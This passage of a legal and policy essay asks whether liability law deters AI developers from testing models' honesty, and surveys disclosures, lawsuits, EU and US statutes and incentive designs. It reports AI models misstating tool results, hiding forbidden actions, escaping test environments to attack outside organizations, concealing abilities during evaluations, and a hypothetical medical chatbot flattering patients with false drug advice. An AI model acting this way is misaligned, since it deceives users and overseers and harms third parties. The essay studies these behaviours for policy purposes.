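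Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain similar admissions. In February the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misstated what a software tool had returned when the tool failed or gave an unexpected result. In April it reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, tried to hide actions that they seemed to recognize as forbidden. Anthropic's researchers also took part in the *AuditBench* study. A company whose policy was to remain ignorant would have little reason to pay for better ways of examining its models.

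Researchers from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have even asked for closer inspection of models. In a joint 2025 paper, described in Tech.co's *Big Tech Researchers Issue Strict Warning About How AI Thinks*, they argued that it is important to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The companies' lawyers may not share the researchers' view.

This evidence shows that AI developers don't refuse to find out whether their models lie, but they could still be avoiding more specific questions. OpenAI's 2.1 percent was an average over ordinary conversations. A company could publish honest averages like this for years without ever sorting the deceptive responses by subject or looking for the people who received them.

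Publishing also helps developers attract researchers who care about safety and reassure business customers that the company looks for faults. For a developer that advertises its caution, as Anthropic does, a candid system card is partly marketing. Developers benefit most from publishing an interesting result from an artificial test, where no real user has been hurt.

### How Europe responded to two disclosures

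OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month or in January.

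The European Commission responded that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

The European Commission's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an October report by Euronews. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A cautious lawyer might tell the next developer that partial disclosures attract regulators' attention without satisfying them.

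That reading would be one-sided, because the Commission seems concerned that AI agents hacked outsiders and has shown no sign of objecting that the companies reported it. Staying silent was also risky, since Hugging Face might have traced the breach to OpenAI, which would then have had to explain both the attack and its silence. Victims can't discover a bad honesty result in the same way, because a user who receives false drug advice can't see what the model represents. The incident therefore gives developers a reason to disclose what somebody else may find, but it is weak evidence about results that only they can see.

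A legal dispute over the incidents could affect testing more. The AI Act exempts research activities, and according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the act reaches that far.

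If the Commission wins that argument, testing will carry more legal risk in Europe, though the extra risk should fall mainly on dangerous tests with poor containment. Asking a medical chatbot a few hundred questions about painkillers can't break into another company's computers, so the precedent gives developers almost no reason to cancel an honesty evaluation. But managers may remember only that two companies ran tests, reported what happened and ended up under investigation.

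### Lawsuits that use the companies' own words

American plaintiffs have also used what AI companies disclose. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, which already faced more than 20 pending lawsuits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes these eight complaints and five private ones filed the same week.

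The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that caused harm, including through dangerous medical advice. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident as evidence that its agents can act maliciously, so they have already used at least one safety disclosure against the company.

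But the states also criticize OpenAI for doing too little research. They cite warnings from whistleblowers, accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and fault it for breaking a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI could have avoided the first criticism by admitting less, but that would have risked strengthening the second. As with Meta, making fewer reassuring statements would have been safer than doing less research.

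In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The opening allegations of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rely heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders about catastrophic risk. The plaintiffs quote Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. They argue from this and other evidence that the companies "know" their systems don't consistently act as intended and can't be reliably controlled.

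Not much of that material is safety research. The clearest example of such research is a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, which the plaintiffs cite through an article in Fortune. Anthropic had to make its statement to investors, because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks. A lawyer who wanted to prevent another complaint like this one would first ask executives to give fewer interviews, and would have much less reason to cancel an honesty evaluation.

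The plaintiffs also use the companies' ignorance against them. They call the systems "black boxes" that the developers don't fully understand, and they stress that OpenAI discovered the July escape only days after it happened. A developer that stopped doing interpretability research would make these allegations easier to prove. The plaintiffs want a court order to stop the harm, so their case depends mostly on what the systems may do next, and a company can't defend itself by saying it never checked.

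No court has yet decided how far these arguments succeed. If judges let plaintiffs use candid system cards freely but dismiss claims about missing tests, developers will have a good reason to test less. The complaints alone don't show whether the litigation will encourage or discourage testing.

### What silence can prove

Suppose an observer thinks that a certain developer is as likely as not to be avoiding some honesty research for fear of liability. If it is, there is a 20 percent chance that a leak or a lawsuit would have revealed this by now. If it isn't, there is nothing to reveal. Finding no evidence should then lower the observer's estimate from 50 percent to

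(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

or 44 percent, which is hardly a change. If exposure had been 90 percent likely, the same silence would have lowered the estimate to 9 percent. Meta may now be close to that situation, after years of leaks and court-ordered disclosure, but AI developers aren't. The suits against OpenAI could change this as plaintiffs obtain internal documents. Even then, documents are much more likely to reveal a test that somebody canceled than a test that nobody dared to propose.

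Visible cuts to safety testing are almost as hard to interpret. Suppose a developer that fears liability has a 60 percent chance of shortening its safety tests, and one that only wants to launch quickly has a 50 percent chance. An observer who thinks the two motives equally likely should respond to news of shortened tests by raising the probability that the developer fears liability from 50 percent to only about 55 percent, because a developer in a hurry is nearly as likely to shorten them.

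The public record therefore offers much better evidence of commercial and reputational pressure at AI companies than of legal deterrence. The case for legal deterrence is an inference from what lawyers have done at Meta and after cyberattacks, since AI developers employ similar lawyers and face similar suits. That is enough to take the possibility seriously but not to accuse any particular developer.

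A more telling comparison would be between topics that cost about the same to research but carry different legal risks. An honesty evaluation costs about as much to run on medieval history as on painkillers, because grading the results doesn't require a doctor. If a developer regularly tested its chatbot's honesty about history but never about medicine, it would be hard to believe that expense was the reason.

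## Do developers have a duty to investigate?

Under a knowledge-based rule, a user who sues a chatbot company has to show that its managers knew about the problem or deliberately avoided learning about it. A duty to investigate legally requires the company to test for the problem or inquire into it, and failing to do so is itself a breach. A court then asks what testing the company should have done, and the managers' beliefs and motives matter much less. A company that never thought of testing is not willfully blind under any definition, but it can easily breach a duty to test.

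American law already imposes several duties to investigate, most of which predate chatbots. The newer AI laws add duties to evaluate, document and report, but none requires a developer to test what its model believes.

### What an expert manufacturer should know

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before his lawsuit against the manufacturers reached trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them. The judges held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, who has to keep up with scientific research. They also recognized a duty to test, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". Ignorance was a poor excuse for these manufacturers, because none of them had ever tested how its insulation affected installers.

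Later courts have often read the duty narrowly, treating a failure to test as part of a claim that the product was badly designed or lacked a warning, rather than as a separate wrong. In 1999, a California appeals court rejected a separate duty to run long-term tests on breast implants. A user of the medical chatbot would therefore have to show that a test would have revealed the fault, and that the company would then have fixed it or warned people.

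Ramakrishnan thinks courts can handle this requirement, because judges often relax the rules on proving causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. For instance, if a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume the victim would have heeded a warning. A court could similarly presume that a company would have acted on a bad result on an honesty test.

The harder question is whether a reasonable developer would have run the test at all. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that developers can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but that the law doesn't expect them to adopt cutting-edge research. Comparing a chatbot's neutral answers with its answers under pressure is probably common enough by now, since it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity and leading developers already publish rates of deception. Probes are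 probably still cutting-edge, because their results depend heavily on the examples used to train them.

Much also depends on whether courts judge developers by good practice or by what the industry usually does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 1932 case about cargo lost from a tow whose tugboat had no working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo, so the court found a breach anyway. Choi suggests that the standard for doctors, whom courts judge by what other doctors do, might suit AI developers better. It would leave room for different approaches in a fast-changing field, and Choi thinks it would still catch obviously unacceptable practices. But it seems a bad rule for honesty testing, because if no developer tested its chatbot's honesty about medicine, none would be liable for skipping the test.

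### What the board should hear about

A company's directors have a separate duty to make sure that bad news can reach them. In 1996, a Delaware court considered a shareholders' lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems to the board. He also wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show bad faith, which makes the duty hard to breach.

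Shareholders usually lose such cases, but they have won some important rulings early in the litigation. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, even though ice cream was the company's only product.

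If the chatbot company sells only medical advice, false advice is about as central a risk to its business as contamination was to Blue Bell's. Directors who never arranged to hear about it could be liable. But the duty requires a reporting system, not any particular test, so a board could satisfy it with a quarterly slide on "model quality" that never mentions honesty. The directors would also pay any damages to the company, so the injured user would get nothing from the suit.

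### Knowledge that the law attributes

American product-safety rules come closer to removing the advantage of ignorance. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must promptly tell a federal commission when it has information suggesting that its product has a dangerous defect. The commission's regulations treat the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints and other reports with due care. The company normally has ten working days to investigate. For fines, the act's definition of "knowingly" includes what a reasonable person exercising due care would have known.

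Under this rule, known as constructive knowledge, the managers who ignored the engineer could not defend themselves by saying they had never confirmed the fault, because a reasonable inquiry would have confirmed it. The rule works less well when the company receives no warning. A parent notices when a crib breaks, but a user who receives flattering drug advice sees no reason to complain, so the company may never receive a report that it would have to check.

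The act probably doesn't cover the chatbot anyway, because it applies to consumer "articles" and excludes medical devices. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of other dangerous products test them partly because regulators can punish companies that don't, and argues that AI companies have lacked this incentive to offset the fear of lawsuits.

### What the AI statutes require

The EU's AI Act imposes the most demanding duties. Their enforcement began on August 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, test them adversarially, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and track and report serious incidents.

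The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation on a large scale. Assessing the last two can easily involve checking whether a model is honest. The code lists a tendency to deceive among the traits to consider, and signatories have to guard against models that hide their abilities during a test. A developer might well use a deception probe for this, but the code doesn't require one. A chatbot that flatters individual patients about painkillers also doesn't obviously pose a systemic risk.

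The code also addresses companies where knowledge is lost even though nobody chose ignorance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking each systemic risk. They must also give those people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. If the chatbot company had assigned these responsibilities for honesty, the engineer with no logs and no budget would have known who was supposed to provide them.

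American states have passed similar but lighter laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is largely based on SB 53.

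SB 53 requires developers to report an incident in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to patients, because it isn't deceiving its developer. False drug advice also isn't a catastrophic risk under the act, because the term covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The chatbot might harm more than 50 people over the years, but those would be separate incidents.

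A developer that promises honesty evaluations in its framework takes on a stricter duty under SB 53, because it then has to run them. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises vague.

| Law | Who has to act | How close it comes to requiring a test of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any developer | Requires one if a reasonable developer would have run it |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Requires evaluations that may include tests for deception |
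| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for the largest | Requires reports of some deception, and any tests the developer has promised |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of software sold in the EU | Requires no test, but imposes liability without fault |

The medical chatbot company is probably too small to fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties or either state law. If it builds on a larger company's model, the larger company may have its own duties but is unlikely to test how the chatbot treats anxious patients after further training.

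### Europe's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive may encourage testing more than the statutes that mandate it, even though the directive doesn't require testing itself. It covers products, including software, marketed after December 9, 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

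An injured user who makes a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This leaves a loophole for a company that never ran an honesty evaluation, because it has no results to disclose and so probably hasn't refused anything.

A second presumption partly closes the loophole. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the user only has to show that a defect is likely, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. The user's lawyer could ask the chatbot the same question twice, once neutrally and once as a hopeful patient, and present the contradictory answers. A company that had run no tests would have little evidence to offer in reply. The presumptions also make testing more attractive, because they make the company more likely to pay for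 a fault it hasn't fixed.

The directive gives developers a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may restrict it. The defense depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so a company that merely failed to look can't use it. The defense should become harder to use as honesty testing improves.

False medical advice may not count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court ruled that, under the old directive, the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product. The chatbot company would compare itself to the newspaper,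 and the user would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. The user's argument seems better, because the company could have repaired the software and prevented the same mistake in every later conversation.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but abandoned it in early 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back.

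### Bills before Congress

No U.S. federal law imposes comparable duties. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

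The three bills differ mainly in who does the testing. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which may not help a paying subscriber. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues mention no honesty test in any of the three bills. They also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

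In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) describes the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act.

### Judging the statement instead of the developer

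Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods" over an honesty rule. Under this standard, neither what the developer knew nor what the model believed matters.

A court or agency would have to decide whether the statement was too likely to be false and whether contemporary AI could have detected this. In one version, human evaluators with all the available evidence give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and a group of benchmark AI systems then does the same. The statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the medical chatbot's statements might be classified as follows.

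| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark AI's score | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Two drugs are safe together, made a week after a little-known study found otherwise | 0.10 | 0.70 | No |
| The same claim a year later, when other AI systems know of the study | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |

The standard compares a system with AI in general, because judging each system by its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak systems, or ones that seem weak. Evans and colleagues would also hold a developer responsible for information it should reasonably have given its system, so a company gains nothing by keeping its chatbot, or itself, uninformed.

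In a simpler version of the test, evaluators put other AI systems in the same situation and see what they claim. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI hat seller that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. If nearly all similar systems would have been more truthful, the claim was negligent. An injured patient's lawyer could run a similar test on rival chatbots in an afternoon, without the company's internal records.

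The comparison fails if every system in a field has the same incentives. If training on users' ratings had led all medical chatbots to flatter patients, they would all make the same false claim. Evaluators would then have to build a benchmark of their own, which could be expensive.

Evans and colleagues also want the worst falsehoods to count for much more than half-truths. They suggest scoring each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. Two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood if *a* is 1, but it takes 16 if *a* is 4.

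The standard has a gap that may grow. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient that a new drug is safe while correctly representing it as dangerous, and no human expert or other AI system has worked out the danger. The statement is a known falsehood but not a negligent one. As a model becomes more capable than the people and AI systems that could check it, its developer will have more need for tests of what the model itself believes.

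Someone also has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues, who worry that political interests could capture the evaluators, would allow an AI system to make almost any properly qualified claim. Deciding what is true seems manageable for claims about brand-name painkillers, but much less so for contested public questions.

### Duties to keep records, and penalties for not looking

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call for requiring developers to produce evidence about AI's risks. They distinguish rules about what developers may do, such as bans, from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to assess risks and keep records. They argue that uncertainty about the risks can justify postponing a ban, but that it is a reason to require assessments and records now, because these reduce the uncertainty.

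Most of the 15 proposals from Casper and colleagues concern documentation. Developers would have to assess risks internally, hire outsiders to assess them too, monitor their systems after release, and report incidents. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Casper and colleagues want these duties partly to counter the usual legal advice against putting dangers in writing. If developers had a duty to document risks, a missing record would itself be a violation.

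Their most useful proposal for honesty testing may be to let courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers. If three rivals had recorded tests of their chatbots' honesty about medicine, the chatbot company would have to explain why it had none. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed, including the EU and the United States, had such a rule in February 2025.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that leading developers have already promised to do much of this. They concede that new information could lead to stricter regulation or more lawsuits. They are right that a democracy shouldn't avoid information for those reasons, but a developer that expects to lose the lawsuits will still want to write as little as the rule allows.

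Ramakrishnan prefers to build on negligence, partly because strict liability gives weak incentives to a company that may go bankrupt. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets loses everything whether its model causes $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Under negligence, taking more care might save the company. Its lawyers can then recommend thorough testing as a protection, which would improve on the advice at Meta.

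Ramakrishnan would let a clear malfunction substitute for proof of carelessness, so that victims don't have to search for internal evidence. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, for example, a jury could find the developer negligent without expert testimony about its tests. The acetaminophen advice might qualify too, if users clearly expect a medical chatbot not to mislead them about doses.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover such incidents, or without having hired independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable for catastrophes, and developers could owe extra damages if they omitted a precaution that a comparable company used.

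Extra damages for not testing could backfire if companies owed less for ignoring a test result. Suppose the chatbot company has a one in four chance of having to pay for an unfixed fault, and would pay double if it hadn't tested. Testing would then save it money. But once it found the fault, a repair would cost $15 million, while leaving the fault would cost an average of $10 million in damages, so the company would leave it. Doubling the damages for ignored results as well would raise that average to $20 million and make the repair worthwhile.

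Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes could fully offset the incentive to avoid evidence of harm, and so concludes that the law must require developers to investigate in advance and give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

### How much testing is enough?

A court applying *Borel* to the chatbot would have to decide how much research the danger justified. In principle, a company should keep testing until the next test costs more than it saves. Suppose the company runs a $1 million test that catches nine faults in ten, and it finds nothing. The chance of a fault falls from 30% to about 4%. A second $1 million test that would catch half of the remaining faults has about a 2% chance of finding one. Finding a fault would save $25 million after paying for the fix, so the second test is worth about $0.5 million on average. That is less than it costs, so a reasonable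 company could stop. If the fault would do $100 million of harm instead of $40 million, the second test would be worth about $1.7 million, and the company should run it.

Courts rarely have numbers like these, and hindsight makes any omitted test look cheap. Choi also notes that, according to a federal framework for AI risk, there is no consensus on how to measure the relevant qualities. Judges might therefore find the company careless for skipping a method that many experts distrust.

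A regulator could help by specifying the tests. If it required a neutral question and a pressured version for each of the 200 most common drugs, the company would know what to do and a court could easily check whether it had. However, specified tests become outdated, and a company may treat them as all it has to do. The EU's reference to the state of the art avoids these problems but brings back some of the vagueness. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum set of tests and revising it every year. The benchmark of Evans and colleagues rises automatically as AI improves.

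### Tests that are likely to find nothing

A company with a duty to test could still choose a weak test, such as a probe trained on the wrong kind of lie. The resulting favorable report might leave it in a better position than if it had never tested. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

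Naming the test helps only until developers train their models on it. A regulator can keep some questions secret or let outsiders choose them, as the bills before Congress would partly do. But the outsiders may not be very independent. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organizations that test models, and these organizations depend on the companies for access.

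A better reply may be for regulators to test the company's detection method. Researchers have built models with known hidden beliefs and behaviors, and a regulator could require the company to show how many of these its method detects. The regulator might require, for example, a method that catches at least 80% of planted lies about drugs with no more than 2% false alarms. The company could choose any method that met the standard, but it would no longer benefit from choosing one that detects little. Planted lies may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the results could overstate how much the method would find in a real product.

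### Duties that begin with awareness

Reporting duties can recreate the incentive not to learn. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that discovers no incidents has nothing to report. The EU's code also counts the days from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. American children's privacy law gives websites a similar incentive not to learn users' ages.

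A legislature can start the reporting period earlier. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident once they learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The engineer's warning might have met that test. But starting the period earlier also gives managers a reason to discourage warnings, unless the law treats the company as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

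The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents. They must consider sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users to report problems. This works for visible harm, but it would miss a patient whose liver failed after false advice from a chatbot if nobody linked the two. To find such cases, the company would also have to sample conversations and test the model.

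Requiring reports on fixed dates avoids the trigger. SB 53 already requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A similar rule for honesty could require a medical chatbot company to report every three months which drugs it tested the chatbot on, how it ran the tests, how many planted lies its method caught and what it found. The company would have to file the report even if it found nothing, and leaving "tests performed" blank would itself be a violation.

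## Which rules would make investigation pay?

A duty to test works poorly if an honest result leaves the company worse off than a vague one, because the company will look for the weakest test that satisfies the duty. Lawmakers can change this by penalizing ignorance more, penalizing bad results less, or letting outsiders investigate. American internet law shows what can happen when lawmakers only remove the penalty for looking.

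### The message board that tried to stay clean

In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted messages accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton sued Prodigy for libel. Three years earlier, a federal court had dismissed a similar claim against CompuServe, a rival service that didn't review the material it carried and had no reason to know what was in it. Prodigy, by contrast, advertised itself as suitable for families and had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete posts.

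In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for its users' messages as a newspaper is for the letters it prints. CompuServe had avoided liability by not looking. (Stratton's founder later went to prison for securities fraud, so the anonymous user was right about the firm, at least in general.)

Congress reversed the result in 1996 with Section 230. Under that law, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, and a website that removes objectionable material in good faith isn't liable for removing it.

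The protection applies whether or not a website moderates. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly, but he lost his lawsuit. The appeals court reasoned that if AOL were liable for posts it knew about, screening messages would increase its liability by giving it more knowledge. The chatbot company has the same problem. But the court's solution left AOL with no legal reason to act on Zeran's complaints.

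Websites moderate anyway, largely because users and advertisers dislike abuse. The chatbot company lacks that motive, since its users like being flattered. A similar law for AI would make honesty testing legally safe without giving this company any reason to do it.

### Making ignorance more expensive

In the earlier calculation, testing the chatbot and fixing any fault cost the company $5.5 million on average. If injured users had only a 0.3 chance of proving their case and making the company pay for an unfixed fault, not testing would cost 0.3 × $12 million = $3.6 million, so the company wouldn't test. Doubling that chance to 0.6 would raise the cost of not testing to $7.2 million, so the company would test. It would also fix any fault it found, because the fix would cost $15 million and leaving the fault alone would cost 0.6 × $40 million = $24 million.

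Courts can make liability easier to establish by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that California law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court held that the motel had to prove that its violation didn't cause the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that skips a required honesty evaluation likewise deprives an injured user of evidence. A court could make the developer prove that the chatbot hadn't stated a known falsehood, or that the falsehood hadn't caused the injury.

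Under an adverse inference, jurors may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. American courts mostly use this against parties who destroy or withhold evidence, and since 2015 the federal rules have required proof of intent before jurors can draw the inference from lost electronic records. A company that never tested has no results to destroy or withhold, so the usual doctrine doesn't apply. A legislature could extend the doctrine so that when a company skips a cheap, standard test, jurors may assume the test would have found the fault.

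Both rules apply only once somebody sues, so they don't help a user who never connects their liver damage with a chatbot. They can also make a company pay for injuries that its product didn't cause, because a developer that never tested a sound chatbot may be unable to prove that it was sound. Nobody seems to have properly measured whether such rules lead companies to test more.

Higher penalties for untested products are less precisely targeted. As with double damages, the company might run the test and keep selling the faulty chatbot unless the law also raised the penalty for ignoring a result.

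### Keeping test results out of lawsuits

A higher chance of proof may not be enough to make the company test if the chatbot has already hurt people. Suppose the company would owe past victims $20 million, but only if a test gave them the evidence. Even with a 0.6 chance of proof for future harm, testing would cost 5.5 + 0.3 × 20 = $11.5 million, and not testing would cost $7.2 million. A rule that kept test results out of lawsuits over past statements would bring the cost of testing back to $5.5 million, so the company would test.

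If the chance of proof stayed at 0.3, the same rule would achieve nothing, because not testing would cost the developer only $3.6 million. A shield removes an obstacle to testing but doesn't give developers a reason to test.

Past victims lose nothing from the shield if the company would never have tested without it, since they would have had no evidence anyway, but they do lose if it would have tested regardless. If future harm were certain to be proved, for instance, not testing would cost the company $12 million, so it would test even if doing so exposed it to the $20 million claim. The shield would then take $6 million on average from injured people without preventing any harm.

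A partial shield is fairer. At a 0.6 chance of proof, the company would still test if it had to pay past victims up to about 28 percent of what it owed them, or $5.7 million. Being open with victims may also cost less than lawyers fear. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation. According to a 2010 study, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the policy.

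The closest existing rule is a self-audit privilege, which keeps the findings of a company's own compliance review out of court. More than 20 American states passed some form of privilege or immunity for environmental audits, starting with Oregon in 1993. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies audited more because of these laws. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities with immunity for self-reporting were more likely to report their violations to federal regulators, but a company can report more violations without auditing more.

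The main danger of an audit privilege is that a company could label every damaging document an audit and so hide evidence of a continuing hazard from regulators and later victims. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposes these privileges and instead reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

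EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out the agency's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995. The agency's civil penalties have two parts, one that takes back what a company gained by breaking the law and one that punishes it. A company pays none of the punitive part if it finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. If it meets all the conditions except the systematic audit, it pays a quarter of the punitive part. The EPA can still collect the company's gain, so that nobody profits by complying late. The agency also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company unless company officials took part in the violation, concealed it or were willfully blind to it. EPA (2021) still offers the same basic terms.

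A similar credit could change the chatbot company's decision. Suppose a regulator could fine it $20 million for having sold a chatbot that stated known falsehoods, and would discover one in five such faults without the company's help. The chance of proof is again 0.6, and the company has no liability to past victims. Not testing would cost 7.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = $8.4 million. If the company had to report what it found and pay the full fine, testing would cost 5.5 + 0.3 × 20 = $11.5 million. A 75 percent reduction in the fine would lower this to $7 million, so the company would test. A 50 percent reduction would lower it to $8.5 million, still slightly more than the cost of not testing.

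The credit can be smaller if the regulator is good at finding faults. If it never found any, the reduction would have to be at least 72 percent, but if it found half of them, 22 percent would be enough. This fits another of Short and Toffel's findings, that facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent enforcement action against them.

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88 percent of the users who answered a survey said they would use it again. But companies naturally like a policy that cancels their fines, and these numbers don't show how many violations they would have found without it. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than half of the respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties, though they had an obvious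 interest in saying so.

Independent studies are less favorable. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found, and concluded in 2004 that the typical self-reported violation was minor, often a failure to file paperwork. Toffel and Short found in 2011 that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, although these facilities may have been more conscientious to begin with.

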